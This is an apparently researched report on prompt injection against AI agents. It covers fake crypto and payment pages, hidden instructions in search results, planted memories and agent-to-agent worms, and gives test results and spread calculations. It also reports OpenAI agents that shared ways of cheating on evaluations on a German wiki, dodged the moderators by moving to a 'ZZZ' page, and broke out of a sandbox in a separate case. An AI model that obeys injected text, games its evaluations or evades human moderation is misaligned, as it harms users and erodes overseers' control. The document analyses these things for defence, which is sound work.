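The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its author again used search terms to attract visitors, and hid text telling models to rank the fake address first for queries such as "DeBank Login" and "Is DeBank safe?". The text included an invented trust score of 9.9 out of 10. The agent only has to recommend the site for this attack to work, because the user takes the remaining steps.

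Zscaler tested both campaigns on 26 models, using an agent it had built. For the first, the agent could browse and pay, had no spending limit, and could decide when to use its tools. This test took place in a sandbox without real money. For the second, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the agent which addresses to trust for DeBank.

| Test | What the agent saw | Models that failed | Other models |
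|---|---|---|---|
| Licence payment | The fake documentation | Two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and two Llama models (3.2 90B Vision Instruct and 3.3 70B Instruct) | 22 did not pay |
| DeBank imitation | The fake site and the official one | None | All 26 avoided the error |
| DeBank imitation | The fake site and other sources, without the official one | GPT-5.4 | 25 avoided the error |
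| DeBank imitation | The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 avoided the error |

Zscaler named only the models that failed. It did not say how often it ran each one, or whether the 22 that sent no money detected the fraud or never reached the payment step. The DeBank results seem partly due to chance, because GPT-5.4 made its mistake with more sources available and answered correctly with fewer. The most useful finding is that no model chose the fake site when the official one was available for comparison.

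### Whether anyone paid

Zscaler checked the cryptocurrency wallet and found payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested. It suspects that the attacker had used the same wallet in earlier scams. SC Media also reported no payment of the small sum. There is therefore no evidence that this page got money from an agent, although card payments would not appear in the wallet's public record.

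Some accounts claim more than this. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in its incident monitor, describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses" and classifies the harm as realised. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as its official view. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* also suggests real payments, but the article describes only attempts and Zscaler's test. Zscaler may have encouraged this misreading by saying that its sandbox results showed "measurable real-world impact".

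A real transfer had taken place two months earlier, by a different route. On May 4, 2026, a user of the social network X took about $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens from a wallet belonging to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. The wallet came from Bankr, whose trading bot carries out commands that users post on X. The attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. According to the reconstruction in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok posted the translation publicly and tagged Bankr's bot, which treated the post as an order to transfer the tokens. CryptoSlate could not examine the attacker's original message, which had disappeared from X.

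Bankr blamed a prompt injection. In a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, it explained that whoever controls an X account controls that account's wallet. The attacker needed to control only one of Grok's replies. The attacker talked to Grok openly and used no poisoned web page, so the case is weak evidence of how often browsing agents lose money. It does show how hard a transfer is to reverse. The recipient soon sold the tokens, and although the database says linked funds were "later returned or converted", the wallet's owner had no power to force this.

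### A payment that looks like part of the task

Suppose the library in the first campaign had been real, with a real $3 licence. A developer who tells an agent to get some code working might want it to pay or to ask first. The agent has to judge whether the fee is genuine and, even if it is, whether this user meant to let it spend money.

It is usually easier to judge whether a user authorised a data leak than whether they authorised a payment. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page has not asked the agent to send a password to a stranger, and a rule against doing so would not interfere with the task. But someone who asks an agent to book a trip has asked it to spend money, and expects it to learn from web pages whom to pay and how much. An attacker then only has to change a detail of an action the user wanted. Some tasks also require sending private data, such as filling in a delivery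 form, and the fake login pages in *LoginTrap* exploited tasks of that sort.

The Comet deletion is a hard case for the same reason. The user had asked the agent to carry out organisation tasks found in the inbox, and the attacker supplied one. OpenAI advises against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" because they make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

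Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that some of these cases have no right answer. Suppose a genuine fee and a fraudulent one still look identical to the agent after every available check. The agent must then pay each with the same probability *p*, so its rates of paying the fraudulent fee (*p*) and refusing the genuine one (1 − *p*) always add up to 1. Only further evidence can reduce that total, for example from the user or from a record the attacker cannot forge. The proof does not show that such identical pairs always exist, and Zscaler's DeBank test suggests that an agent with a trustworthy reference can often tell the real site from the fake.

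Small fees suit attackers because they make caution harder to justify. In an invented example, one such fee in ten is fraudulent, each fee is $3, and refusing a genuine one costs the user $20 in lost work. Always paying loses an average of $0.30 per request to fraud, while always refusing loses an average of $18 in work. An agent that weighed only these costs would keep paying until about 87% of the fees were fraudulent. The example leaves out fraudsters who obtain card details, who may take far more than $3. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen amounts of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

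Agents are also poor at judging what their users have authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant permission only to summarise messages, then showed it emails requesting a reply. The open model Llama 3.3 70B replied to about half of them, whether or not the email claimed prior approval. SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist injections, replied to more than 85%. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an attacking model rewrote its emails after each failure, often inventing an earlier message from the user. It eventually got the assistant to reply in 96.7% of scenarios.

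Models sent fewer unauthorised messages when the user stated a limit. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested email threads that combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

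A valid signature on a payment order does not prove that the user authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed "mandates" for purchases made by agents. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that an injection acts while the agent is still choosing what to buy, before the order is signed, so the signature can be valid on an order the user never wanted. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a service listing with a false "compliance note" that led several commercial models to redirect a payment to the attacker. The transaction had valid signatures and left a normal-looking audit trail.

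Hossen's defence recorded what the user had authorised before the agent read any page, and the service compared each request with that record. The service rejected the unauthorised request in all 70 attacks and accepted all 73 actions that users had specified. But it would also reject a legitimate webhook address if the user had not named it. If applied to licence fees, the rule would block every fee the user had not specified in advance, and the user would have to restate the task to pay a genuine one.

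The attacker can still try to influence the user through the agent. In 49 of the 53 blocked attempts to approve an app, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access as a next step. If the user did so, the service would have no reason to refuse, because the authorisation would really come from the account holder.

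## Spreading misinformation

A hijacked agent can give its user a false answer even if its designer has removed its ability to buy, send or delete things.

A hijacked agent can misinform its own user with only the permission to read content and answer questions. It can misinform other people only if it also has somewhere to publish, such as a social media account, a website or a feed it can write to. A false post may reach thousands of people or none, whereas a false answer reaches one person, who asked for it and is inclined to believe it.

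### How an attacker can bend an answer

An injection lets an attacker influence what the agent reports about text that other people wrote, which goes beyond putting a falsehood on their own web page. Greshake and colleagues warn that an injected model could give wrong summaries of other people's documents and emails, or of search results. Someone who can only post a comment on a page can therefore try to change the summary of the whole page. The risk is greatest when the user can't easily check the answer, for instance because the source is long or in a foreign language.

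An attacker can also make the agent omit a source, as Bing Chat did with *The New York Times* in the 2023 demonstrations. If a user asks what patients think of a clinic, for example, the agent might leave out two critical reviews. Every sentence in the answer may be accurate, so checking each one against its source would not reveal the omission. The user would have to repeat the search to find the missing reviews.

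Citations make an answer look verified. Greshake and colleagues found that a chatbot hijacked by an injected prompt might run further searches for evidence to support the attacker's claim, and show the user only some of its sources. They add that a follow-up question from the user, such as "why do you say so?", may have prompted those searches. Some attackers want the citation itself, as with an injection in Forcepoint's collection that asked agents to credit a consultant.

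That injection was also undisclosed promotion, where the user sees a recommendation but not the reason for it. Promotion probably earns attackers more than most other falsehoods, because a user who asks which product to buy intends to spend money. An injection can also save a preference for the product in the agent's memory, where it may affect later answers.

Search chatbots make similar mistakes without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention an early incident in which chatbots cited one another's misinformation.

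### The Guardian's test of ChatGPT search

In December 2024 the British newspaper *The Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search function, which was then available only to paying customers. It asked ChatGPT about a camera reviewed on a website made to look like a product review page. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the answers matched the fake reviews on the page. In some tests the page also contained a hidden instruction to rate the product only positively, which ChatGPT followed even though the reviews were negative.

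The newspaper also found that hidden text could work without containing any instructions. The Star (2025) gives the example of a page with a lot of hidden praise for a product, which could lead ChatGPT to assess the product favourably despite negative reviews on the same page. This is closer to deception than to hijacking, although a person viewing the page would see only the criticism.

Neither heise nor The Star reports how often the attacks worked, and OpenAI has since replaced the models involved, so the test is useful mainly as an early demonstration on a commercial search product. When the news site TechCrunch asked about the attack, OpenAI did not address it specifically but said it used a variety of methods against malicious sites and was continually improving them. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher consulted by *The Guardian*, thought OpenAI could solve part of the problem.

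The security company Tenable was reporting a related flaw to OpenAI at the time. Its test site showed the injection only to ChatGPT's search crawler and served everyone else a harmless page, so a search engine could index the site as legitimate. According to Tenable's advisory, OpenAI had not yet deployed a fix.

### The BBC's invented contest

In 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on a personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article put Germain first, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Germain said in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

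Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, according to Futurism. The other chatbots sometimes flagged the article as a possible joke, so Germain added a statement that it was not satire, which seemed to work. Germain mentions no hidden text or instructions to a model.

A second invented article, about traffic officers who excel at hula-hooping, produced the same result. When the interviewer searched for the subject during the programme, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, described officers who do not exist.

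| Test | What the page contained | Instruction to the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian*, 2024 | Negative reviews and a hidden order to be positive | Yes | ChatGPT praised the product |
| *The Guardian*, 2024 | Negative reviews and hidden praise | No | ChatGPT could be led to a positive assessment |
| BBC, 2026 | An invented article in plain view | No | Google and ChatGPT repeated it; Claude did not |

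Companies use the BBC's method for profit. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Germain also found AI answers that drew on a fake study of a medical product and on sponsored financial advice. Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew of the problem and were working on it.

Comparing sources can expose false content only if other sources exist. Nobody but Germain had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival article claiming the hot-dog-eating title, the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. By then a BBC article and several blog posts had repeated Germain's claim. Germain suspects that this coverage helped, even though the BBC article said the claim was false. If so, debunking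 a falsehood can make it more prominent in the text chatbots read, but this is a guess from one case.

Zscaler's DeBank test, in which no model chose the fake site over the official one, fits the same pattern. An injected instruction is harder to counter with other evidence than false content is, because a model that obeys the instruction can be made to ignore that evidence. In *The Guardian*'s test, ChatGPT disregarded contrary evidence on the same page because the hidden text had asked for a positive rating.

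Users could compare sources themselves, but many don't open them. Germain says Google now sends as much as 70% less traffic to other sites for some kinds of searches, because people read the AI answer without visiting the sites.

### How persuasive AI can be

A false answer does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured how much AI can change people's opinions.

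*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had prepared for the topics and could win cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

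AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%, which suggests that false claims also help to persuade.

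Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is probably the most important result for hijacked agents, because it suggests that users will not spot false statements from the conversation alone, though the evidence is correlational.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

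### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in those experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that could discuss a topic only once it came up. They built the chatbot themselves, with web search and the other usual features, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

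For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

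Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The covert arguments shifted that vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was statistically significant in a one-sided test but about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

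One reason for the difference was that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to make it more likely to come up.

This explains only part of the gap. The average effect of the secret instructions is roughly the increase in the share of people who received the argument, multiplied by the effect on those who received it:

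0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

The instructions raised the share of people who received the argument by 51 percentage points, so those who received it moved by about 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. This estimate assumes that the instructions influenced people only through conversations in which they received the argument.

The chatbot could persuade people. In a separate test, both models behind it, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, strongly changed opinions on basic income in a single open conversation. A more likely explanation is that a passing mention has little effect on opinions. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

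### What the experiments imply for a hijacked agent

The 21-point shift is a poor estimate of how much a poisoned web page would change someone's politics, because neither study involved an injection. In both, the people running the chatbot gave it its persuasive instructions, which applied throughout the conversation and conflicted with no other instructions. A poisoned page has to reach the agent first, and the model has to follow its instructions against the wishes of both developer and user. Even then, the page may affect only one answer.

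The 1-point shift is also a poor estimate, because Velez and colleagues' chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. People seldom talked about anything close to it. An agent, by contrast, usually reads a page because its user has asked about the page's subject. The attacker reaches fewer people than a chatbot company could, but does so when they are looking for information on that subject.

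A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, about five times the effect of the covert arguments on basic income. Three weeks later the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. Here too the slant came from the chatbot's own instructions, but a user who gets a one-sided answer to a question is in much the same position whether the slant came from the company or from a web page.

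Velez and colleagues acknowledge that biased sources could have larger effects than they measured. They connect this with "generative engine optimization", the practice of writing web content to influence AI answers, and cite a July 2026 *New York Times* article about politicians trying to change what chatbots say about them.

For now, few conversations give attackers a chance to spread election falsehoods. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the US midterms. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. That is still a large number of people on a service with many millions of users, but they may be hard to persuade, because people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be politically engaged, and such people rarely change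 their views.

Compared with users of the unmodified chatbot, users of the covert one rated theirs slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that slants its own chatbot therefore risks losing customers, but someone who poisons a web page doesn't run that risk, because users will blame the agent or its maker.

Both studies measured opinions about policy, on which people may already have views. Many of the falsehoods a hijacked agent could tell concern facts that the user knows nothing about, such as what customers thought of a camera, which address belongs to a bank, or when a bill is due. A single sentence may be enough to mislead the user, who may act on it within minutes, long before the persuasion fades. Small effects on political opinion are therefore poor evidence that misinformation from hijacked agents is harmless.

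### Publishing to other people

If an agent can post, an outsider may be able to choose what appears under its owner's name. The thief who took tokens from Grok's wallet chose what Grok posted by asking openly on X, but an instruction on a web page could exploit the same permission.

A 2026 case shows how much agents can publish when they have this permission. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits between May and June to DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone can edit. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, puts the total at 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months. Stanciuc's figure works out to about 250 edits a day, and Townsend's upper figure to about 200.

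The headlines use "hijack" to mean that the agents took over the site. No outsider had taken control of the agents. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they were working on evaluation tasks for OpenAI and used the wiki as a message board to share ways of cheating. OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning that the AI had failed to follow human intentions. The agents wrote for one another and were not trying to persuade the public.

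Volunteers had trouble keeping up. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent noticed that they were working in alphabetical order and directed the others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Outside researchers did not trace the edits to OpenAI's agents until late August. A hijacker flooding a small site with false claims might expect similar delays.

Fortune (2026) reported that these agents were authorised to access the web, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke out of a sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face. Other sites may have received similar posts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that by September 10, volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and much of the activity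 had not been independently confirmed.

The number of posts is a poor measure of how many people read them. DseWiki was largely dormant, so its 15,000 edits may have had very few human readers. On Wikipedia, which has a huge audience, the Wikimedia Foundation also found attempted edits by OpenAI's agents that were never published (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Wikipedia allows bots to edit only if their operators disclose them and community editors approve them, and OpenAI's agents had not followed those rules.

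An attacker who only wants a large volume of false posts also has little reason to hijack an agent. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Such groups can run as many agents of their own as they can afford. One false post from a health authority's account could do more harm than thousands on an abandoned wiki, so a hijacked agent is worth more to these groups if it controls something they can't easily create, such as an account with many followers or the right to edit a trusted organisation's website.

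None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a web page making agents publish political falsehoods. The DseWiki agents published a great deal, but no outside attacker was involved and there was no political message. In the wallet theft, an outsider controlled a public post, but did so to steal tokens. The closest case in subject matter dates from May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball. Velez and colleagues cite it to illustrate how a company could steer users through its chatbot's instructions or training, and they do not attribute it to a web page.

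Such a case could also be hard to recognise. The volunteers who searched for OpenAI's agents could read the posts, but they could not tell who was running the agents on most of the newly found sites.

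## Attacks that last or pass to other agents

Most of the attacks described so far end with the session and affect only agents that read the poisoned page. But an agent that can write to a memory it reads in later sessions may keep serving the attacker long after it has left the page. An agent that writes things other agents read can also pass the attack to agents that never visited the page. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) note in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* that those agents may pick up the injection from an ordinary summary or from a subtask they are given.

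Both permissions make the other harms worse. A hijacked agent that can make payments might send money to a stranger once, or every month if the attacker has planted a memory.

### From a web page to a later conversation

An agent's memory is usually plain text, such as a chat assistant's list of facts about its user or a coding agent's files of rules and notes about a project. An attacker can exploit this with a web page that gets the agent to save a note. In a later session, the note appears alongside things the user asked the agent to remember, and there may be nothing in the context to show that it came from a stranger.

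In May 2024, soon after ChatGPT gained a memory feature, Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could make it save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, calling it a model safety issue, not a security concern. Rehberger then built a more harmful version, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When a user of ChatGPT's Mac app had it read a poisoned website, ChatGPT saved an instruction from the site in its memory. It followed that instruction in every later chat, sending the user's messages and its own replies to Rehberger's server by loading an invisible image.

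OpenAI fixed the image leak in September 2024, but attackers could still use websites to plant memories that could mislead the user in later chats.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies now plant memories in AI assistants as a form of advertising, which Microsoft (2026) calls "AI recommendation poisoning". A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI" that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor gets a useful summary and may never notice the instruction to remember the company.

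Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools make the buttons easy to add, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the preference, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its assistant, Copilot. Because the sample came from email, it also gives little evidence of how many websites carry such buttons.

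Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages, a common defence, doesn't stop these buttons, because the button's text arrives as the user's own message. The technique is a borderline case of indirect prompt injection because the user submits the instruction, though usually without having read it.

A saved preference may also help people other than the company. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections, so an assistant that trusts the site may give extra weight to a stranger's comment there.

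### How often a planted memory works

Two studies from July 2026 seem to disagree about how easily outsiders can write to an agent's memory. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (*Bad Memory*, 2026) found it difficult to use outside content to make Claude Code or Codex overwrite their memory files, but they tried this only in early exploration and give no success rate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, 2026) succeeded in most attempts to plant false memories with a single email.

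The effort put into the attack probably explains much of the difference. Hand-written injections also had a 0% success rate in the email study, against both OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit running Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then trained a model to write the emails, rewarding it when a simulated agent saved the false memory without revealing this in its reply. Against agents that checked the inbox on a schedule, these emails succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw and 71.4% on the Claude agent. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the memory, did not disclose this and acted on the memory in a later session.

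The test cases somewhat favoured the attacker, because the researchers kept only the 108 of 200 candidate memories that changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when inserted directly. They expect the attack to work through other outside content too, but tested only email.

Asking the agent to report its actions made the attack much harder to hide. When users asked OpenClaw to check their mail, the attack succeeded 75% of the time, but only 1.8% when they also asked what the agent had done. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of the cases where users asked for a report, so they would have had to read the report and delete the memory.

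Gadgil and colleagues' main experiment began with a malicious rule already in one of the agent's files. In ten trials each, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed a rule to expose the user's SSH key. But Opus installed an outdated package with known security flaws in nine trials, and GPT-5.5 did so in eight. GPT-5.5 also recommended the attacker's chosen credit card every time.

An agent that refuses to follow a planted rule may still leave it in place. When the researchers ran three sessions in a row with the same attack, the rule survived in 97% of the sequences with Opus. In one example, Opus identified the rule as a probable injection, ignored it, and asked the user whether to delete it. A user who later switched to a weaker model would still be exposed to any rule left in place. GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but it copied the instruction to install it into the most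 trusted file in the workspace.

The later harm can be hard to spot. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an imported note that tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in expense summaries. After the note is gone, the user asks for a routine summary and gets a complete one with the wrong recipient. Agents that had saved such a rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later decisions, depending on the product and model. The test encouraged agents to save the rule by asking them to adopt a working convention.

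A smaller test in the same study planted the rule through images on web pages. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 saved the rule in 52.5% of cases. It made the attacker's choice in a later session in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean. Planted rules faded slowly in another test, where Claude Code agents running GPT-5 that had saved a rule followed it 70% of the time in the next session and 60% after four unrelated sessions.

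### Worms that spread between agents

A worm is an attack that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. The 1988 Morris worm spread across the early internet within hours. Morris II, a 2024 experiment named after it, spread between email assistants that look up old messages when drafting new ones. As *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes it, the attacker sends an email containing a prompt that tells the assistant to repeat it. Each assistant that retrieves the email leaks data and forwards the prompt to the next assistant.

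Morris II was tested on simplified assistants in a test environment, and its prompt did not take lasting control of them. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that spreads between agents running unmodified OpenClaw software and stays in their memory. The worm gets an agent to save instructions in a file that OpenClaw loads at every start. The instructions are to carry out the attacker's task and to pass the worm on to other agents in shared chats.

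The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five models. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the text, carried out the task after a restart and then passed the worm on. This happened in 63% of trials. The success rate was 51% when the infected agent shared a link to a poisoned web page, 55% when it sent the text directly, and 82% when it recommended a malicious add-on.

Another test let the worm travel through chains of up to five agents using MiniMax-M2.5, the model that had complied most often. Chains averaged 4.1 agents when they used a web link and 3.0 when they passed on the text itself. Models reworded the text as they repeated it, so an order from a "coordinator" could turn into a suggestion from a peer.

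*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that moved between different agent products through the files they keep, without any human action.

### When an attack grows

Suppose each hijacked agent's output reaches *n* other agents and a share *q* of them obey. Each hijacked agent then hijacks *n* × *q* others on average, so the attack grows only if:

*n* × *q* > 1

With *n* = 20, an obedience rate of 3% means that each hijacked agent hijacks an average of 0.6 others. Each round of hijackings is then smaller than the one before, and one hijacked agent leads to only 1.5 more in total, on average. At a rate of 8%, each hijacked agent hijacks an average of 1.6 others, and the tenth round alone would contain about 110 agents. The threshold here is 5%, so a modest change in how often models obey can decide whether an attack dies out.

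Memory makes an attack more likely to grow because each hijacked agent has more time to reach others. If an agent is hijacked for one session, reaches five new agents, and 8% of them follow the injected instructions, it hijacks 0.4 agents on average and the attack dies out. If a note planted in its memory keeps it hijacked for four sessions, it reaches 20 agents and hijacks 1.6 on average, so the attack grows.

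*AgentWorm* applies the same condition to its own results, assuming that each agent has five contacts. The table shows how much the outcome depends on allowing the worm up to three attempts per target.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | *n* × *q*, first attempt | *n* × *q*, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 2.7 | 3.9 |
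| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Every value is above 1, but the five contacts are an assumption. With four contacts, Kimi-K2.5 would fall below the threshold on a first attempt. The success rates may also understate the spread, because they leave out agents that passed the worm on without carrying out the attacker's task. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the task in 48% of trials but passed the worm on in 55%.

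### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes an average, so an attack can still die out by chance. If each of 20 agents independently has an 8% chance of obeying, an attack that starts from one agent will die out about a third of the time.

Agents also differ in how many others read their output. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested attacks that spread through material agents shared with one another, and found that a few agents did most of the spreading. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read agent in its run. At a hijack rate of 3%, an agent whose posts reach 2,000 others would hijack 60 of them, even if the typical agent reaches only 20. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that when a few members have a very large share of a network's connections, the obedience rate an attack needs to grow falls towards zero.

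An attack spreads more slowly as it runs out of new agents to reach. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the average number of new infections per infected agent fell below 1 for this reason, and total infections grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially.

Models also respond differently to the same text, so a worm may spread among agents that use one model and stall when it reaches another. If most agents run the same model, a text that works on one will probably work on many. A filter lowers *q*, but a text that gets past a widely used filter may get past it everywhere.

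Taking down the source page helps only against some worms. In *AgentWorm*'s web version, every infected agent passes on the same web address, so removing that page would stop new infections by that route. Agents that had already saved the text would keep it. A worm that carries its whole text in messages has no page to remove, though it may become less effective as models reword it.

Owners can also clean infected agents, which is necessary because the agents in *AgentWorm* never cleaned themselves. In all 90 tests, the text was still in their files after five restarts. The paper projects that if owners cleaned half of the infected agents in each round, between 37% and 58% of agents would still be infected at any time. This projection again assumes five contacts, and that a cleaned agent is as vulnerable as before.

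### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The *AgentWorm* experiments ran on isolated private networks, so they show what could happen among real users' agents, not what has. The closest real cases match the attack only in part. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a real campaign in which malicious add-ons in ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, altered agents' memory files so that the attack would last. That attack reached agents through the marketplace, not from other hijacked agents.

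The OpenAI agents on DseWiki passed messages to one another with no attacker involved, but an outsider could have left instructions for them on the same pages.

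## How often hijacking is attempted and how often it works

Researchers have measured in some detail how many injections are on the web. Estimates of how often agents follow the injections they read range from below 1% to nearly 90%, depending on who wrote the attack and for which agent. Almost no confirmed harm from poisoned web pages has been reported outside researchers' own tests.

### Injections on the public web

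Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, most of them variants of an order to disregard earlier instructions. They searched for these phrases across 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After reviewing 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections. Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers, supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

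In the Common Crawl data, the 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The searches of Censys and Shodan don't show how common injections are, because they were only for injections.

Far fewer people wrote the injections than there are pages containing them, because site owners copy the same text across many pages. The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 sites. Across all three sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Five of the ten most widespread templates each appeared on only one or two sites, and together accounted for 4,274 injections, more than a quarter of the total.

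The researchers also sorted the injections by apparent purpose. One injection could have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid or restrict use of the content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve somebody's reputation or ranking | 1,521 | 139 |
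| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections are meant only to produce garbage, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Among the disruptive injections, 157 are meant to get a command executed, for instance to delete files or database tables. Of the 13 injections meant to steal information, nine target the developer's standing instructions and four target other secrets. At most 170 injections, about 1% of the total, are therefore meant to run commands or steal data.

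Nearly a fifth of the Common Crawl injections came from people posting on someone else's site. Most of these, 2,124 (17.6% of the total), were in material such as job postings. Another 220 (1.8%) were in comments and other user posts, the route used in the Comet attack. The share in comments and user posts may be higher across the whole web, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

Injections also tend to stay online. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on sites ranked below 100,000, so an agent that keeps to well-known sites should encounter fewer of them.

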